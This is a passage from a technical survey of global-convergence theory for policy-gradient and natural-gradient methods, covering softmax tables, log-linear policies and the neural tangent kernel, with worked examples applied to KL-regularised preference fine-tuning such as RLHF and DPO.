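# Global convergence of policy-gradient methods for neural-network policies, and what it says about online preference-based fine-tuning

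## The optimisation problem behind preference-based fine-tuning

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Developers use these methods to fine-tune large language models on preferences. People or other models compare pairs of responses, and training shifts the model toward the kind of response that wins. The policy is then a neural network with billions of weights, and the objective is a non-convex function of those weights, so training by small improvements can stall well below the optimum. Global convergence means that training gets arbitrarily close to the optimum of the stated objective.

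Convergence theorems concern only whether training reaches the objective's optimum, not whether that optimum is desirable. The objective usually contains a reward estimated from a limited set of human judgements, so a policy can be optimal for the estimate even if the people who gave the judgements would dislike it.

### One action or many

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Theorists describe this in two ways.

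The simpler description is a contextual bandit, in which the model receives a prompt x, chooses a whole response y as a single action, and gets one reward r(x,y). Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, call this a reasonable simplification because only the text changes as the model writes, and it changes deterministically. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that many analyses of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) use the same simplification. This makes the set of actions enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens.

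The other description is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent moves through a series of states and acts in each. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the MDP for language models: the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The reward for quality arrives only with the last token. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) covers a somewhat broader class of problems, in which transitions are deterministic but may be unknown. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues for the token-level view on the ground that a map from prompts to distributions over sentences does not capture how the model generates text.

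Both descriptions apply to the same model, since the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. They differ in what an algorithm has to estimate. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the best-known algorithm in this area, uses the token-level view when it trains a value network to predict future reward from each partial response. The alternatives RLOO and GRPO often give the whole response a single score. The reward model scores the complete response in either case. The choice of description matters for convergence theory because some bounds grow with the number of states or actions, and the objective has a different shape in each.

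### From comparisons to an objective

Comparisons become rewards through the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response to another a logistic function of their difference in reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A reward advantage of 1 therefore means winning 73% of comparisons. To fit a reward model, one chooses the function r that makes the observed choices most likely. Liu and colleagues point out that only reward differences can be identified from such data, because adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the likelihood unchanged. The model excludes cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A later section covers such preferences.

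Maximising the fitted reward alone invites trouble, since the policy can drift to strange responses that the reward model overrates. The usual remedy is a penalty for leaving the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before preference-based fine-tuning. This gives the KL-regularised objective:

J(π) = E_x [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} r(x,y) − β·KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ].

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from π_ref.

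If π may be any distribution at all, the best policy has a closed form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Take a prompt with two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 1 and 0, and set β = 0.5. The weights are e² ≈ 7.39 and 1, so the better response gets probability 7.39/8.39 ≈ 0.88. At β = 0.1 it gets more than 0.9999. The reference policy matters just as much: had it given the better response a probability of only 0.01, the optimum at β = 0.5 would be about 0.07, and a response with reference probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

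The formula gives π*, but nobody can compute Z(x), a sum over all 10^470 responses, or write arbitrary probabilities into a network. Training therefore has to find weights whose policy comes close to π*.

### How far a policy falls short

The same algebra gives an exact expression for the shortfall of any policy. Take logarithms in the formula for π* and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

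Put this into J(π). The π_ref terms cancel, which leaves J(π) = E_x[β·log Z(x)] − β·E_x KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x)). The first term does not depend on π, and the second vanishes at π = π*. Hence

J(π*) − J(π) = β·E_x KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x)).

In the two-response example, the maximum of J is about 0.72. The reference policy scores 0.5, and the gap of 0.22 equals β times its divergence from π*. A policy that always gives the better response scores 0.65, because the extra penalty it incurs relative to π* is larger than the extra reward it gains.

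KL divergence is convex in its first argument, so J is concave in the probabilities of whole responses and has a single peak. In this description, the problem becomes non-convex only when a network's weights produce the probabilities.

At the token level, the objective can be non-concave even without a neural network. Suppose a response earns reward 1 only if two tokens in a row are right, and the model gets them right with probabilities p and q. Expected reward is then pq, which is 0 when p = q = 0 and 1 when p = q = 1. At p = q = 0.5 it is 0.25, but a concave function would have to be at least 0.5 there. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves this kind of non-concavity for MDPs. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) notes that an entropy penalty does not generally remove it unless the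 penalty is unreasonably large.

Optimisation becomes harder when the policy is controlled by weights. Let the model in the two-response example give the better response probability p = σ(θ), with a single weight θ. The slope of the objective in θ is p(1 − p)(1 − βθ). With β = 0.5, it is zero only at the optimum, θ = 2, where p = 0.88. But at θ = −10 the slope is only 0.00027, although the objective is about 1.06 below its maximum. The objective has a very long, nearly flat region, even though it has no false local maximum. In a real network, the same weights also serve every prompt, so a step that helps on one can hurt on another.

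### The policy gradient and its natural version

Training needs the slope of J without computing a sum over all responses. The policy-gradient theorem supplies it. In the form that Agarwal and colleagues use for an MDP,

∇V(θ) = (1/(1 − γ))·E_{s∼d, a∼π_θ}[ ∇log π_θ(a|s)·Q(s,a) ].

V is the expected total reward, γ < 1 discounts later rewards, d is the distribution of states that the policy visits, and Q(s,a) is the expected future reward after action a in state s. For whole responses and the KL-regularised objective the theorem reduces to

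∇J(θ) = E_{x, y∼π_θ}[ ∇log π_θ(y|x)·( r(x,y) − β·log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ) ].

In practice, the training algorithm samples responses from the current model, scores each one, and raises or lowers its log-probability in proportion to the score. Subtracting the prompt's average score leaves the expected gradient unchanged and often makes the gradient estimate less noisy. A critic is a learned estimator of Q, and its errors carry over into the gradient.

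The plateau occurs because the expectation is over the model's own samples, so a good response that the model almost never produces contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

The natural policy gradient corrects for this by measuring step size in policy space. It multiplies the gradient by the (pseudo-)inverse of the Fisher information matrix:

θ ← θ + η·F(θ)⁻¹·∇J(θ), with F(θ) = E[ ∇log π_θ · ∇log π_θᵀ ].

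F measures how strongly the policy responds to a change in each direction of the weights. In the two-response example, F is the single number p(1 − p), the same factor that flattened the slope, and dividing the gradient by it leaves 1 − βθ. With step size η = 1, each natural-gradient step halves the distance to the optimum, so four steps from θ = −10 raise the probability of the better response to 0.78. A thousand ordinary gradient steps with the same η move θ only to about −9.7. The next section gives the rates for larger problems. For a network with billions of weights, F is too big to invert, so large-scale training relies on methods that need less computation. PPO, for instance, clips the ratio between new and old probabilities to limit each change.

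### Online and offline data

In online preference-based fine-tuning, the current policy generates responses, the responses are compared or scored, and the policy is updated. The updated policy then generates the next round of responses.

Standard RLHF with PPO carries out the loop with a reward model in place of the judge. Developers first collect comparisons on a fixed set of responses and fit the reward model to them. At each step, PPO then samples new responses from the current policy and scores them with the reward model. As Song and colleagues stress, the human judgements behind these scores are not updated. In this literature, "online" often means only that the responses are newly sampled.

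Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues put the expression for r in terms of π* into the Bradley–Terry model, where log Z(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a classification loss on the policy itself, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the other:

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β·log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ].

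Its gradient raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. In the original method, the pairs form a fixed dataset, so training is offline. Online DPO keeps the same loss but draws the two responses from the current policy at each round and has a human or model judge choose between them. A plain DPO step on those pairs still does not account for how changing the weights changes which pairs come next. The bilevel formulation in a later section includes this dependence.

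How much can be learned from a fixed dataset depends on its coverage, meaning how much probability the policy that produced the data gives to the best policy's responses. Suppose the data compare only responses A and B, and the reference policy never produces a third response, C. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of π(A) to π(B). A policy that puts 99% of its probability on C can therefore match the loss of π*, even though its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. An online method would soon sample C and apply the KL penalty to it.

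Song and colleagues prove a formal version of this contrast. Global coverage requires π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) to stay below a constant for every policy π, and they prove that DPO needs it to guarantee reaching the best policy. Online RLHF can rely on local coverage, which bounds the ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. The local constant is always finite but can be huge. They calculate that it may reach exp(ε/π(y|x)) for policies within divergence ε, which is about 500 million when ε = 1 and π(y|x) = 0.05.

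Their comparison defines the online method's output as the exact maximiser of the objective, and so assumes that the optimisation succeeds. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, criticise the earlier statistical literature for making the same assumption and studying only the errors in the reward. A separate proof is needed to show whether gradient steps on a network find the maximiser.

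### What a convergence theorem may be claiming

Authors use "convergence" for results of very different strength. The weakest common version is convergence to a stationary point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as the folklore guarantee for policy-gradient methods. It requires little more than a smooth objective and gradient estimates that are correct on average, and it doesn't guarantee that the policy at that point is good.

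A stronger theorem guarantees convergence to the best policy in the class, which is the set of policies the architecture can represent. By the shortfall identity, this best policy is the one in the class with the smallest average KL divergence to π*. It is the best policy overall only if the class contains π*, and assuming that it does is a form of realizability. A table with a separate entry for every state and action always satisfies this condition. For a neural network it has to be assumed, and theorems that don't assume it include an error term that more training cannot remove.

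Convergence bounds also differ in which policy they describe. Many proofs bound the best iterate, which is the best policy seen at any point in training. Chi and colleagues state such a bound for projected gradient ascent. For the natural policy gradient, they state a last-iterate bound, which applies to the policy at the end of training. A best-iterate bound can hold even if the policy gets worse after its peak, and finding that peak afterwards requires evaluating the saved policies.

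Finally, speed can mean the number of updates or the number of samples. Results that assume exact gradients give only the number of updates. Sample complexity is the number of samples needed to come within ε of the optimum. For one offline method, Chi and colleagues give a sample complexity proportional to C*/ε², so halving the error takes four times the data. C* is a concentrability coefficient, which is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the best policy takes an action in a state to how often the data-generating policy does. The method therefore needs more samples when the data rarely include what the best policy would do.

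Li and colleagues bound the shortfall using separate terms for the number of updates and the number of prompts. They assume that the true reward is known and linear in fixed features, and that the prompts cover the feature space well enough. After T steps of gradient ascent on n prompts, the shortfall is then of order T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. Halving the first term takes 16 times as many updates. With stochastic gradients, that term becomes T^(−1/8), and halving it takes 256 times as many. The second term depends only on the number of prompts, which must quadruple to halve it.

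### From a local search to a global guarantee

Gradient ascent only ever uses local information, so a global theorem needs some fact that ties the local slope to the distance from the top. The usual one is gradient domination. Write J* for the maximum of J. The condition is that, for some constant C and all θ in the region of interest,

J* − J(θ) ≤ C·‖∇J(θ)‖.

If the gradient is zero, the right-hand side is zero and so is the shortfall. Every stationary point is therefore a global optimum, even if the function is not concave, and the folklore guarantee becomes a global one. The condition also gives a convergence rate when the objective is smooth. If L bounds how fast the gradient can change, a gradient step of size 1/L raises J by at least ‖∇J‖²/(2L). Combining the two inequalities shows that the shortfall after t steps is at most 2LC²/t.

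The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition uses the squared gradient instead:

J* − J(θ) ≤ ‖∇J(θ)‖²/(2μ), for some μ > 0.

Each step now gains at least μ/L times the current shortfall, so it multiplies the shortfall by at most 1 − μ/L. If the gradients are exact, the shortfall therefore shrinks exponentially. If they are estimated from samples, noise eventually dominates unless the steps shrink or the batches grow.

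Whether any of this is useful depends on the constants C and μ. In the two-response example, the objective has a single peak and the PL condition holds on any bounded range of θ. But the largest μ the condition permits is about 0.14 at θ = 0, where the policy equals the reference, and only 0.000000035 at θ = −10. A convergence proof must therefore either allow for a rate about four million times worse or show that training never reaches θ = −10.

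These constants also depend on coverage. Agarwal and colleagues prove a form of gradient domination for MDPs in which the policy's parameters are the action probabilities themselves. Their constant is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the best policy visits a state to how often the current policy does. The two-token example shows why this ratio is needed. At p = q = 0, the gradient of pq is zero even though the policy earns nothing. This policy never produces the right first token, so it never visits the state in which the second token matters. The ratio is therefore infinite, and the inequality still holds but gives no information.

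The absence of bad stationary points is also not enough to guarantee a fast rate. Li and colleagues prove, under their coverage assumption, that all stationary points of the training objective are equally good, but they note in a footnote that this does not imply the PL condition. Their result only covers points where the gradient is exactly zero, and training can spend a very long time in regions where the gradient is tiny but nonzero.

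## Proofs for tabular and log-linear policies

The simplest policy to analyse is a table that holds one adjustable score θ(s,a) for each action a in each state s. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, with π(a|s) proportional to exp(θ(s,a)). Language models don't use such a table because it would need a separate entry for every possible response or token. But a table can approximate any policy arbitrarily closely, and changing the scores in one state doesn't affect the other states, so if training is slow even here, the cause must be the objective or the softmax. Log-linear policies compute the scores from fixed features instead, which restores some of the parameter sharing between responses that a network has.

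### The performance difference lemma

Expected reward is not concave in the policy even for a table, as the two-token example showed. Most proofs get around this with an identity that Kakade and Langford (2002) used in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Define the advantage of an action as A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s). It measures how much better it is to take action a now and follow π afterwards than to follow π throughout. For any two policies π and π′,

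V(π′) − V(π) = (1/(1 − γ))·E_{s∼d^π′, a∼π′}[ A^π(s,a) ].

To prove this, we follow π′ and, at each step, compute the reward plus γ times V^π of the next state, minus V^π of the current state. On average, this equals the advantage of the action just taken. In the discounted sum over all steps, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving the total discounted reward of π′ minus the value of π at the start.

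In the two-token example, the policy gets each token right half the time, so its expected reward is 0.25. Getting the first token right raises the expected reward to 0.5, an advantage of 0.25. Getting the second one right then raises it to 1, an advantage of 0.5. The example has no discounting, so the advantages add up to 0.75, which is the policy's shortfall from the maximum reward of 1.

The lemma makes the problem tractable because the policy gradient is built from the same advantages. For a softmax table,

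∂V/∂θ(s,a) = (1/(1 − γ))·d^π(s)·π(a|s)·A^π(s,a).

If the current policy is suboptimal, then by the lemma some action in some state has a positive advantage. The gradient raises that action's score unless the policy never reaches the state or never takes the action. A softmax table gives every action some probability, so a suboptimal policy can't be a stationary point as long as training visits every state. But progress can nearly stop if d^π(s) or π(a|s) becomes very small.

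When a whole response counts as one action, there is only one state per prompt and the argument becomes very short. Write y* for the best response to a prompt. Its advantage equals the whole shortfall, so the gradient on its score is π(y*) times the shortfall. Hence

V* − V(θ) ≤ ‖∇V(θ)‖ / π(y*).

This is gradient domination, with a constant that depends on where training currently is.

### Rates for the plain gradient

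Agarwal and colleagues used this structure to prove that the plain policy gradient on a softmax table converges to the best policy. They assume exact gradients, a small enough step size, and a starting distribution that gives every state positive probability. Their theorem is asymptotic, so it gives no bound on the number of steps.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved a convergence rate in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. Let c be the lowest probability of the best action during training. When each action is a whole response, gradient domination holds throughout with constant 1/c, and the argument from the previous section bounds the shortfall after t steps by 2L/(c²t), where L bounds how fast the gradient can change. The constant c is positive because, by the asymptotic theorem, the best action's probability tends to 1 and so can't come arbitrarily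 close to 0. But c depends on the whole course of training, so it isn't known in advance.

A case with three responses shows why c can be smaller than the probability at the start. Let the rewards be 1, 0.9 and 0, and let the current probabilities be 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The expected reward is 0.892, so the advantages are 0.108, 0.008 and −0.892. The plain gradient multiplies each advantage by its probability:

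| Response | Reward | Probability | Advantage (natural gradient on the score) | Plain gradient on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | 0.108 | 0.0011 |
| Second-best | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.008 | 0.0078 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.01 | −0.892 | −0.0089 |

Under the plain gradient, the second-best response's score rises fastest because the policy already produces that response almost every time. The best response's score rises more slowly, so its probability falls. With a step size of 1, it falls to about 0.0055 before it begins to recover, and it takes roughly 2,000 steps to pass one half. Expected reward rises throughout, so the problem would not be visible in a training curve.

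Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) built a much worse case in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*. Their MDP has a long chain of states with three actions in each. The gradient lowers the probability of the right action in one state until the policy is nearly optimal in other states. The longer this lasts, the longer the probability takes to recover, and the delays compound along the chain. The number of steps therefore grows exponentially with the size of the problem, even with a uniform initial policy and exact gradients. This lower bound is compatible with the 1/t rate because the constant in that rate contains the exponential factor.

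### Rates for the natural gradient

For a tabular softmax policy, the natural policy gradient changes each score in proportion to its advantage, without the factors d^π(s) and π(a|s). In the three-response example, the best response now gains fastest, and its probability passes one half after 46 steps of size 1.

For whole responses, each natural-gradient step multiplies the probability of y by exp(η·r(y)) and rescales the results to sum to one. Each such step lowers log(1/π(y*)) by at least η times the shortfall that remains after it. This logarithm can't fall below zero, so the shortfalls over T steps add up to at most log(1/π₀(y*))/η, where π₀ is the starting policy. The shortfall never increases from one step to the next, so after T steps it is at most

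log(1/π₀(y*)) / (ηT).

The performance difference lemma extends the argument to MDPs. It expresses the shortfall as an average over the states that the *best* policy visits, with weights that stay fixed throughout training. One can therefore apply the single-state argument in every state and add up the results. From a uniform start, Agarwal and colleagues bound the shortfall by log|A|/(ηT) + 1/((1 − γ)²T), where |A| is the number of actions. This bound does not depend on the number of states and grows only logarithmically with the number of actions.

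### The KL penalty as an entropy bonus

Much of the theory concerns entropy regularisation, in which the objective adds β times the entropy of the policy, −E log π, as a reward for staying random. Preference-based fine-tuning penalises divergence from a reference policy instead. The two are the same problem with a different reward, because

r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = [ r(x,y) + β·log π_ref(y|x) ] − β·log π(y|x).

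The KL-regularised objective with reward r is therefore the entropy-regularised objective with reward r + β·log π_ref. In the earlier two-response example, with β = 0.5 and a reference probability of 0.01 for the better response, the modified reward is about −1.30 for the better response and −0.005 for the worse one, so the optimum gave the better response a probability of only 0.07. When some responses are very unlikely under the reference policy, the modified reward also has a much wider range than r, which changes the constants in theorems that assume rewards between 0 and 1.

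With entropy regularisation, Mei, Xiao and colleagues prove that the shortfall of the plain gradient shrinks exponentially, like e^(−Ct). The proof establishes a PL condition whose constant depends on the current policy, then shows that the constant stays above zero during training. Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, give a general version of the inequality. For whole responses and the KL penalty it reduces to

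‖∇J(θ)‖² ≥ β·min_y π(y)²·(J* − J(θ)).

The minimum runs over all responses, not just the best one, because the regularised optimum assigns each a particular probability. Labbi and colleagues also note that nobody has proved a polynomial rate for this combination of softmax and entropy, and that the objective still has large flat regions.

The natural gradient again avoids the problem. For whole responses, one step replaces log π by (1 − ηβ)·log π + η·(r + β·log π_ref), and the optimum satisfies log π* = (r + β·log π_ref)/β, both up to normalizing constants. So each step multiplies the difference between log π and log π* by 1 − ηβ, whatever the probabilities are, and a step size of 1/β reaches the optimum in one step. For MDPs, Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* that the error in the Q-function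 shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ per step for any step size up to (1 − γ)/β. At the largest allowed step size, this factor is γ.

### What these constants mean for text

If a model gives each token of a 50-token response a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about 10^−15. Such responses are common, and many good answers are even less likely. If this is the best response, then c is at most 10^−15 and the factor 1/c² in the 1/t bound is at least 10^30. The bound under the KL penalty is at least as weak, because its PL constant uses the square of the smallest probability of any response.

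The bound for the natural gradient contains log(1/π₀(y*)), which is only about 35 for the same response. With a step size of 1, the bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 after about 350 steps. But an exact natural-gradient step on this table would require the reward of every possible response.

Treating each token as an action makes the probabilities larger, but the theorems for the plain gradient then require training to have a positive probability of starting from each partial response. Fine-tuning doesn't meet this condition because it always starts from prompts.

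The tabular theorems give no useful guarantee for text, but they also don't prove that fine-tuning a real model takes 10^30 steps. Their bounds describe a worst case in which the policy learns about each response separately, whereas a network that learns to answer one question more clearly will probably answer others more clearly too. A later section covers gradients that researchers have measured in language models.

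Labbi and colleagues address the bad constants by replacing the softmax. The softmax policy with scores x is the distribution ν that maximises the average score minus KL(ν ‖ π_ref). They replace KL with a more general f-divergence, use the resulting "f-softargmax" as the policy, and penalise the objective with the same divergence. Their main example is the Tsallis divergence with a parameter α between 0 and 1, under which the probability of a low-scoring action falls as a power of its score rather than exponentially. If two actions are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores 20 points lower, the softmax gives the lower-scoring action a probability of about 2 × 10^−9, whereas the Tsallis version with α = 0.5 gives it about 0.004. Gradients on low-scoring actions are therefore much larger, and the PL constant becomes polynomial in the problem's parameters instead of exponential.

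The result is for tabular policies and requires changing both the policy's output layer and the penalty, so it does not apply to the standard KL-regularised objective. Polynomial dependence on the number of actions is also of little help when there are 10^470 actions. It would be more useful at the token level, where a typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries.

### When responses share features

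A log-linear policy gives each response y a feature vector φ(y) and sets its score to θ·φ(y). θ usually has far fewer weights than there are responses, so raising one score changes others too. As a result, plain policy gradient can get stuck at a bad policy.

*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies the simplest such case, with one state and no regularisation. Earlier work, mostly on the natural gradient, bounded the shortfall by an optimisation error plus an approximation error, which measures how badly linear functions of the features fit the rewards. The paper shows by example that the approximation error does not predict whether the plain policy gradient succeeds.

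One of their examples has three actions with rewards 12, 8 and 4 and features (8,0), (2,5) and (2,1). The weights (1.5, 1) reproduce the rewards exactly, so the approximation error is zero. Suppose the policy almost always takes the second action, occasionally takes the worst, and hardly ever takes the best. The gradient then mostly reflects the comparison between the second action and the worst, so it moves θ along the difference of their features, (0,4). This changes the three scores in proportion to 0, 20 and 4. The best action becomes less likely relative to even the worst, so it has still less influence on the next gradient. From this start, the policy converges to the second action and gets a reward of 8 instead of 12.

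Another example has rewards 12, 8 and 3 and features (8,0), (4,2) and (2,0). The same situation now moves θ in the direction (2,2), which changes the scores in proportion to 16, 12 and 4. Learning to prefer the second action to the worst one therefore raises the best action's score most, and policy gradient converges to the best policy from every starting point. A third example also converges from every starting point, although its approximation error is about 14.2 and its rewards differ by at most 3.

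For three actions, where action 1 is the best and action 3 the worst, the theorem places two conditions on the features. Some linear function of the features must rank the actions in the same order as the rewards, and the vectors φ₂ − φ₃ and φ₁ − φ₃ must have a positive inner product. The second condition means that favouring action 2 over action 3 also favours action 1 over action 3. For more actions, the theorem requires similar inequalities for many triples of actions. Tabular policies satisfy these inequalities automatically. For language-model features, they would have to hold across an enormous number of responses, and checking them requires knowing the order of the true rewards.

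### How the KL penalty removes the traps

The picture changes when the objective includes a KL penalty and the policy class matches the reward. In Li and colleagues' analysis of RLHF, the reward is linear in the features, r(x,y) = w·φ(x,y), and the policy has the form of the closed-form optimum,

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(θ·φ(x,y)).

They call this the posterior Boltzmann class. It contains the reference policy, at θ = 0, and the optimum, at θ* = w/β. The gradient of the objective over the training prompts is

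∇J(θ) = β·V(θ)·(θ* − θ),

where V(θ) is the covariance matrix of the features under the current policy, averaged over the prompts.

Li and colleagues use this formula to prove the result mentioned earlier, that every stationary point is a global optimum. The inner product of the gradient with θ* − θ equals β times the variance of (θ* − θ)·φ(x,y) over responses, averaged over the training prompts. If the gradient is zero, this variance must be zero on every training prompt, so the scores under θ and θ* differ only by a constant for each prompt. Constants cancel in the softmax, so the two policies are identical on the training prompts. The proof works however few features there are, as long as the reward is linear in them.

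The same formula shows that training cannot diverge towards a bad policy. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so a small gradient step never increases the distance between θ and θ*. Training therefore stays in a bounded region where the smallest positive eigenvalue of V(θ) has a positive lower bound, and with exact gradients the shortfall shrinks exponentially. In the trap with rewards 12, 8 and 4, the reward is linear in the features, so the gradient method would escape with any β > 0.

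Convergence may still be very slow, because V(θ) is nearly zero when the policy almost always gives the same response, as on the plateau of the two-response example, and because a small β puts the optimum w/β far away. The guarantee also holds only if the true reward is linear in the features. Otherwise, the gradient formula gains an extra term and the proof fails.

For MDPs, *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) derives a gradient with the same structure, a Fisher information matrix times the difference between θ and a target. But this target depends on the current policy's Q-function and shifts as the policy improves, so the distance to the optimum need not decrease at every step.

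Their proof therefore confines θ in a different way. They first assume realizability, meaning that every policy's regularised Q-function is linear in the features, up to a term that depends only on the state. This gives a PL condition whose constant depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix. The objective improves throughout training and the costs are bounded, so the KL term stays bounded. If the KL term grows without limit whenever θ does, θ must stay bounded too. The eigenvalue then stays above some positive number, and the shortfall from the optimum shrinks exponentially. The theorem applies to continuous-time training with exact gradients.

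The step about the KL term depends on the features, and Chen and colleagues give an example where it fails. In their example, the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the features are piecewise-linear "hat" functions. One direction of θ gives every action in the middle third the same, highest score. As θ grows in that direction, the policy approaches the uniform distribution on that third, so its KL divergence from the uniform distribution on the whole interval approaches log 3 instead of infinity. To exclude such cases, they require the set of highest-scoring actions to have probability zero under the reference distribution for every relevant direction of θ. Trigonometric and Bernstein-polynomial features satisfy this condition when actions are continuous.

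Text cannot satisfy this condition because a language model chooses from a finite set of tokens or responses, each with positive reference probability, and at least one of them has the highest score. The theorem is therefore more relevant to problems such as robot control, where actions vary continuously. The closest available result for text is the one on the Boltzmann class, which treats the response as a single action.

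### What changes when gradients come from samples

All the rates so far assume exact gradients. In practice, training estimates the gradient from only a few sampled responses per prompt, and a response with probability 10^−15 will almost certainly never be sampled.

Sampling can reverse the ranking of the methods. Suppose the natural gradient is run on the three-response example, with the reward of each response estimated from a single sample. The estimate is the observed reward divided by the response's probability if the policy drew that response, and zero otherwise, which is correct on average. The first draw is the second-best response with probability 0.98, and with a step size of 1 its score then rises by about 0.92. The odds of the best response against it fall by 60%, which makes the same draw more likely next time. The chance that training only ever draws this response is about 97%.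 Subtracting the average reward as a baseline before dividing would cut the first rise to about 0.008.

The plain gradient is more robust. Under their feature conditions, Lin and colleagues prove that it converges to the best action with probability 1 when the algorithm draws one action per step and observes a noisy reward. They track the difference between the best action's score and each other action's score, and split its change into expected progress and noise. The noise shrinks as the policy settles on one action, and the accumulated progress eventually exceeds it. The expected shortfall then decreases like 1/T, but the constant again contains the inverse square of the lowest probability the policy ever gives the best action. They warn that this constant can be exponentially large.

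Their theorem also requires a tiny step size, at most about 2 × 10^−10 for a table with the three rewards above. A second theorem extends a 2024 result of Mei and co-authors for tables and removes this restriction, showing that any constant step size leads to the best action with probability 1. However, it guarantees a weaker rate. The average shortfall falls like log(T)/T, but only after an initial period whose length the theorem does not bound.

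These theorems concern objectives without a KL penalty, where the best policy always picks the same action. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy is random, but r − β·log(π/π_ref) equals β·log Z(x) for every response under that policy. If the reward is itself noiseless, subtracting this common value removes the sampling noise at that optimum too.

Labbi and colleagues prove explicit bounds on the last iterate for regularised tabular policies trained with sampled gradients. The number of samples required is exponential in at least one problem parameter for softmax with entropy, and polynomial for their Tsallis version. The only earlier method in their comparison with a polynomial sample guarantee adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective, and its guarantee does not cover the last iterate.

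Less is known for log-linear policies with a KL penalty. Li and colleagues analyse a stochastic method that samples prompts but still averages exactly over all responses to each one. A later section covers log-linear policies in online preference-based fine-tuning, with the SAIL method.

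## The neural tangent kernel and the first global theorem for neural policies

The proofs for log-linear policies depend on fixed features, but a neural network's features change as its weights are trained. The first global theorems for neural policies avoid this problem by assuming a network so wide that its features hardly change during training. Theorists call this the kernel regime, or lazy training.

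### A network that is nearly linear in its weights

The standard example is a network with one hidden layer of m neurons. Its input x is a vector of length 1 that encodes a state and an action together, such as a prompt and a response. Its output is

f(x; W) = (1/√m)·Σ_r b_r·ReLU(w_r·x),

where the sum runs over the neurons and ReLU(u) equals u for positive u and 0 otherwise. Each neuron has a weight vector w_r, which starts as a random vector of length about 1, and a sign b_r, which is +1 or −1 at random. Training changes the weight vectors, collectively called W, and leaves the signs alone.

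The factor 1/√m keeps the initial output about the same size at every width. The m neurons contribute terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so their sum before scaling is of order √m.

The gradient of the output with respect to w_r is

φ_r(x) = (b_r/√m)·x if w_r·x > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Stacked together, these gradients form a feature vector φ_W(x), and the output is φ_W(x)·W. This looks like the score of a log-linear policy, except that the features depend on W. They depend on W only through which neurons are on for x, meaning those with w_r·x > 0. As long as the same neurons stay on, the output at x is exactly linear in the weights.

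Suppose training keeps W within a distance R of its starting point. The squared movements of the m neurons then sum to at most R², so the root-mean-square movement per neuron is at most R/√m. A single neuron could move by the full R, but only if the others did not move at all. With R = 1 and a million neurons, the root-mean-square movement is at most 0.001, compared with a starting length of about 1 for each neuron.

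A neuron that moves by 0.001 can switch on or off for x only if w_r·x started within 0.001 of zero. With 100-dimensional inputs, about 0.8% of the neurons start that close. Those that switch also contribute very little to the output, because w_r·x is still tiny afterward. If every neuron moves by 0.001, the switches change the output at x by at most about 0.008 compared with a network whose features stay fixed.

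The output can change much more. Each neuron's contribution changes only slightly, but training can push all the contributions in the same direction, moving the output at x by up to about 0.7. The network can therefore learn a substantially different function while remaining almost linear in its weights.

### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and co-authors introduced in 2018, is the inner product of the gradient features at two inputs:

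K(x, x′) = φ_W(x)·φ_W(x′).

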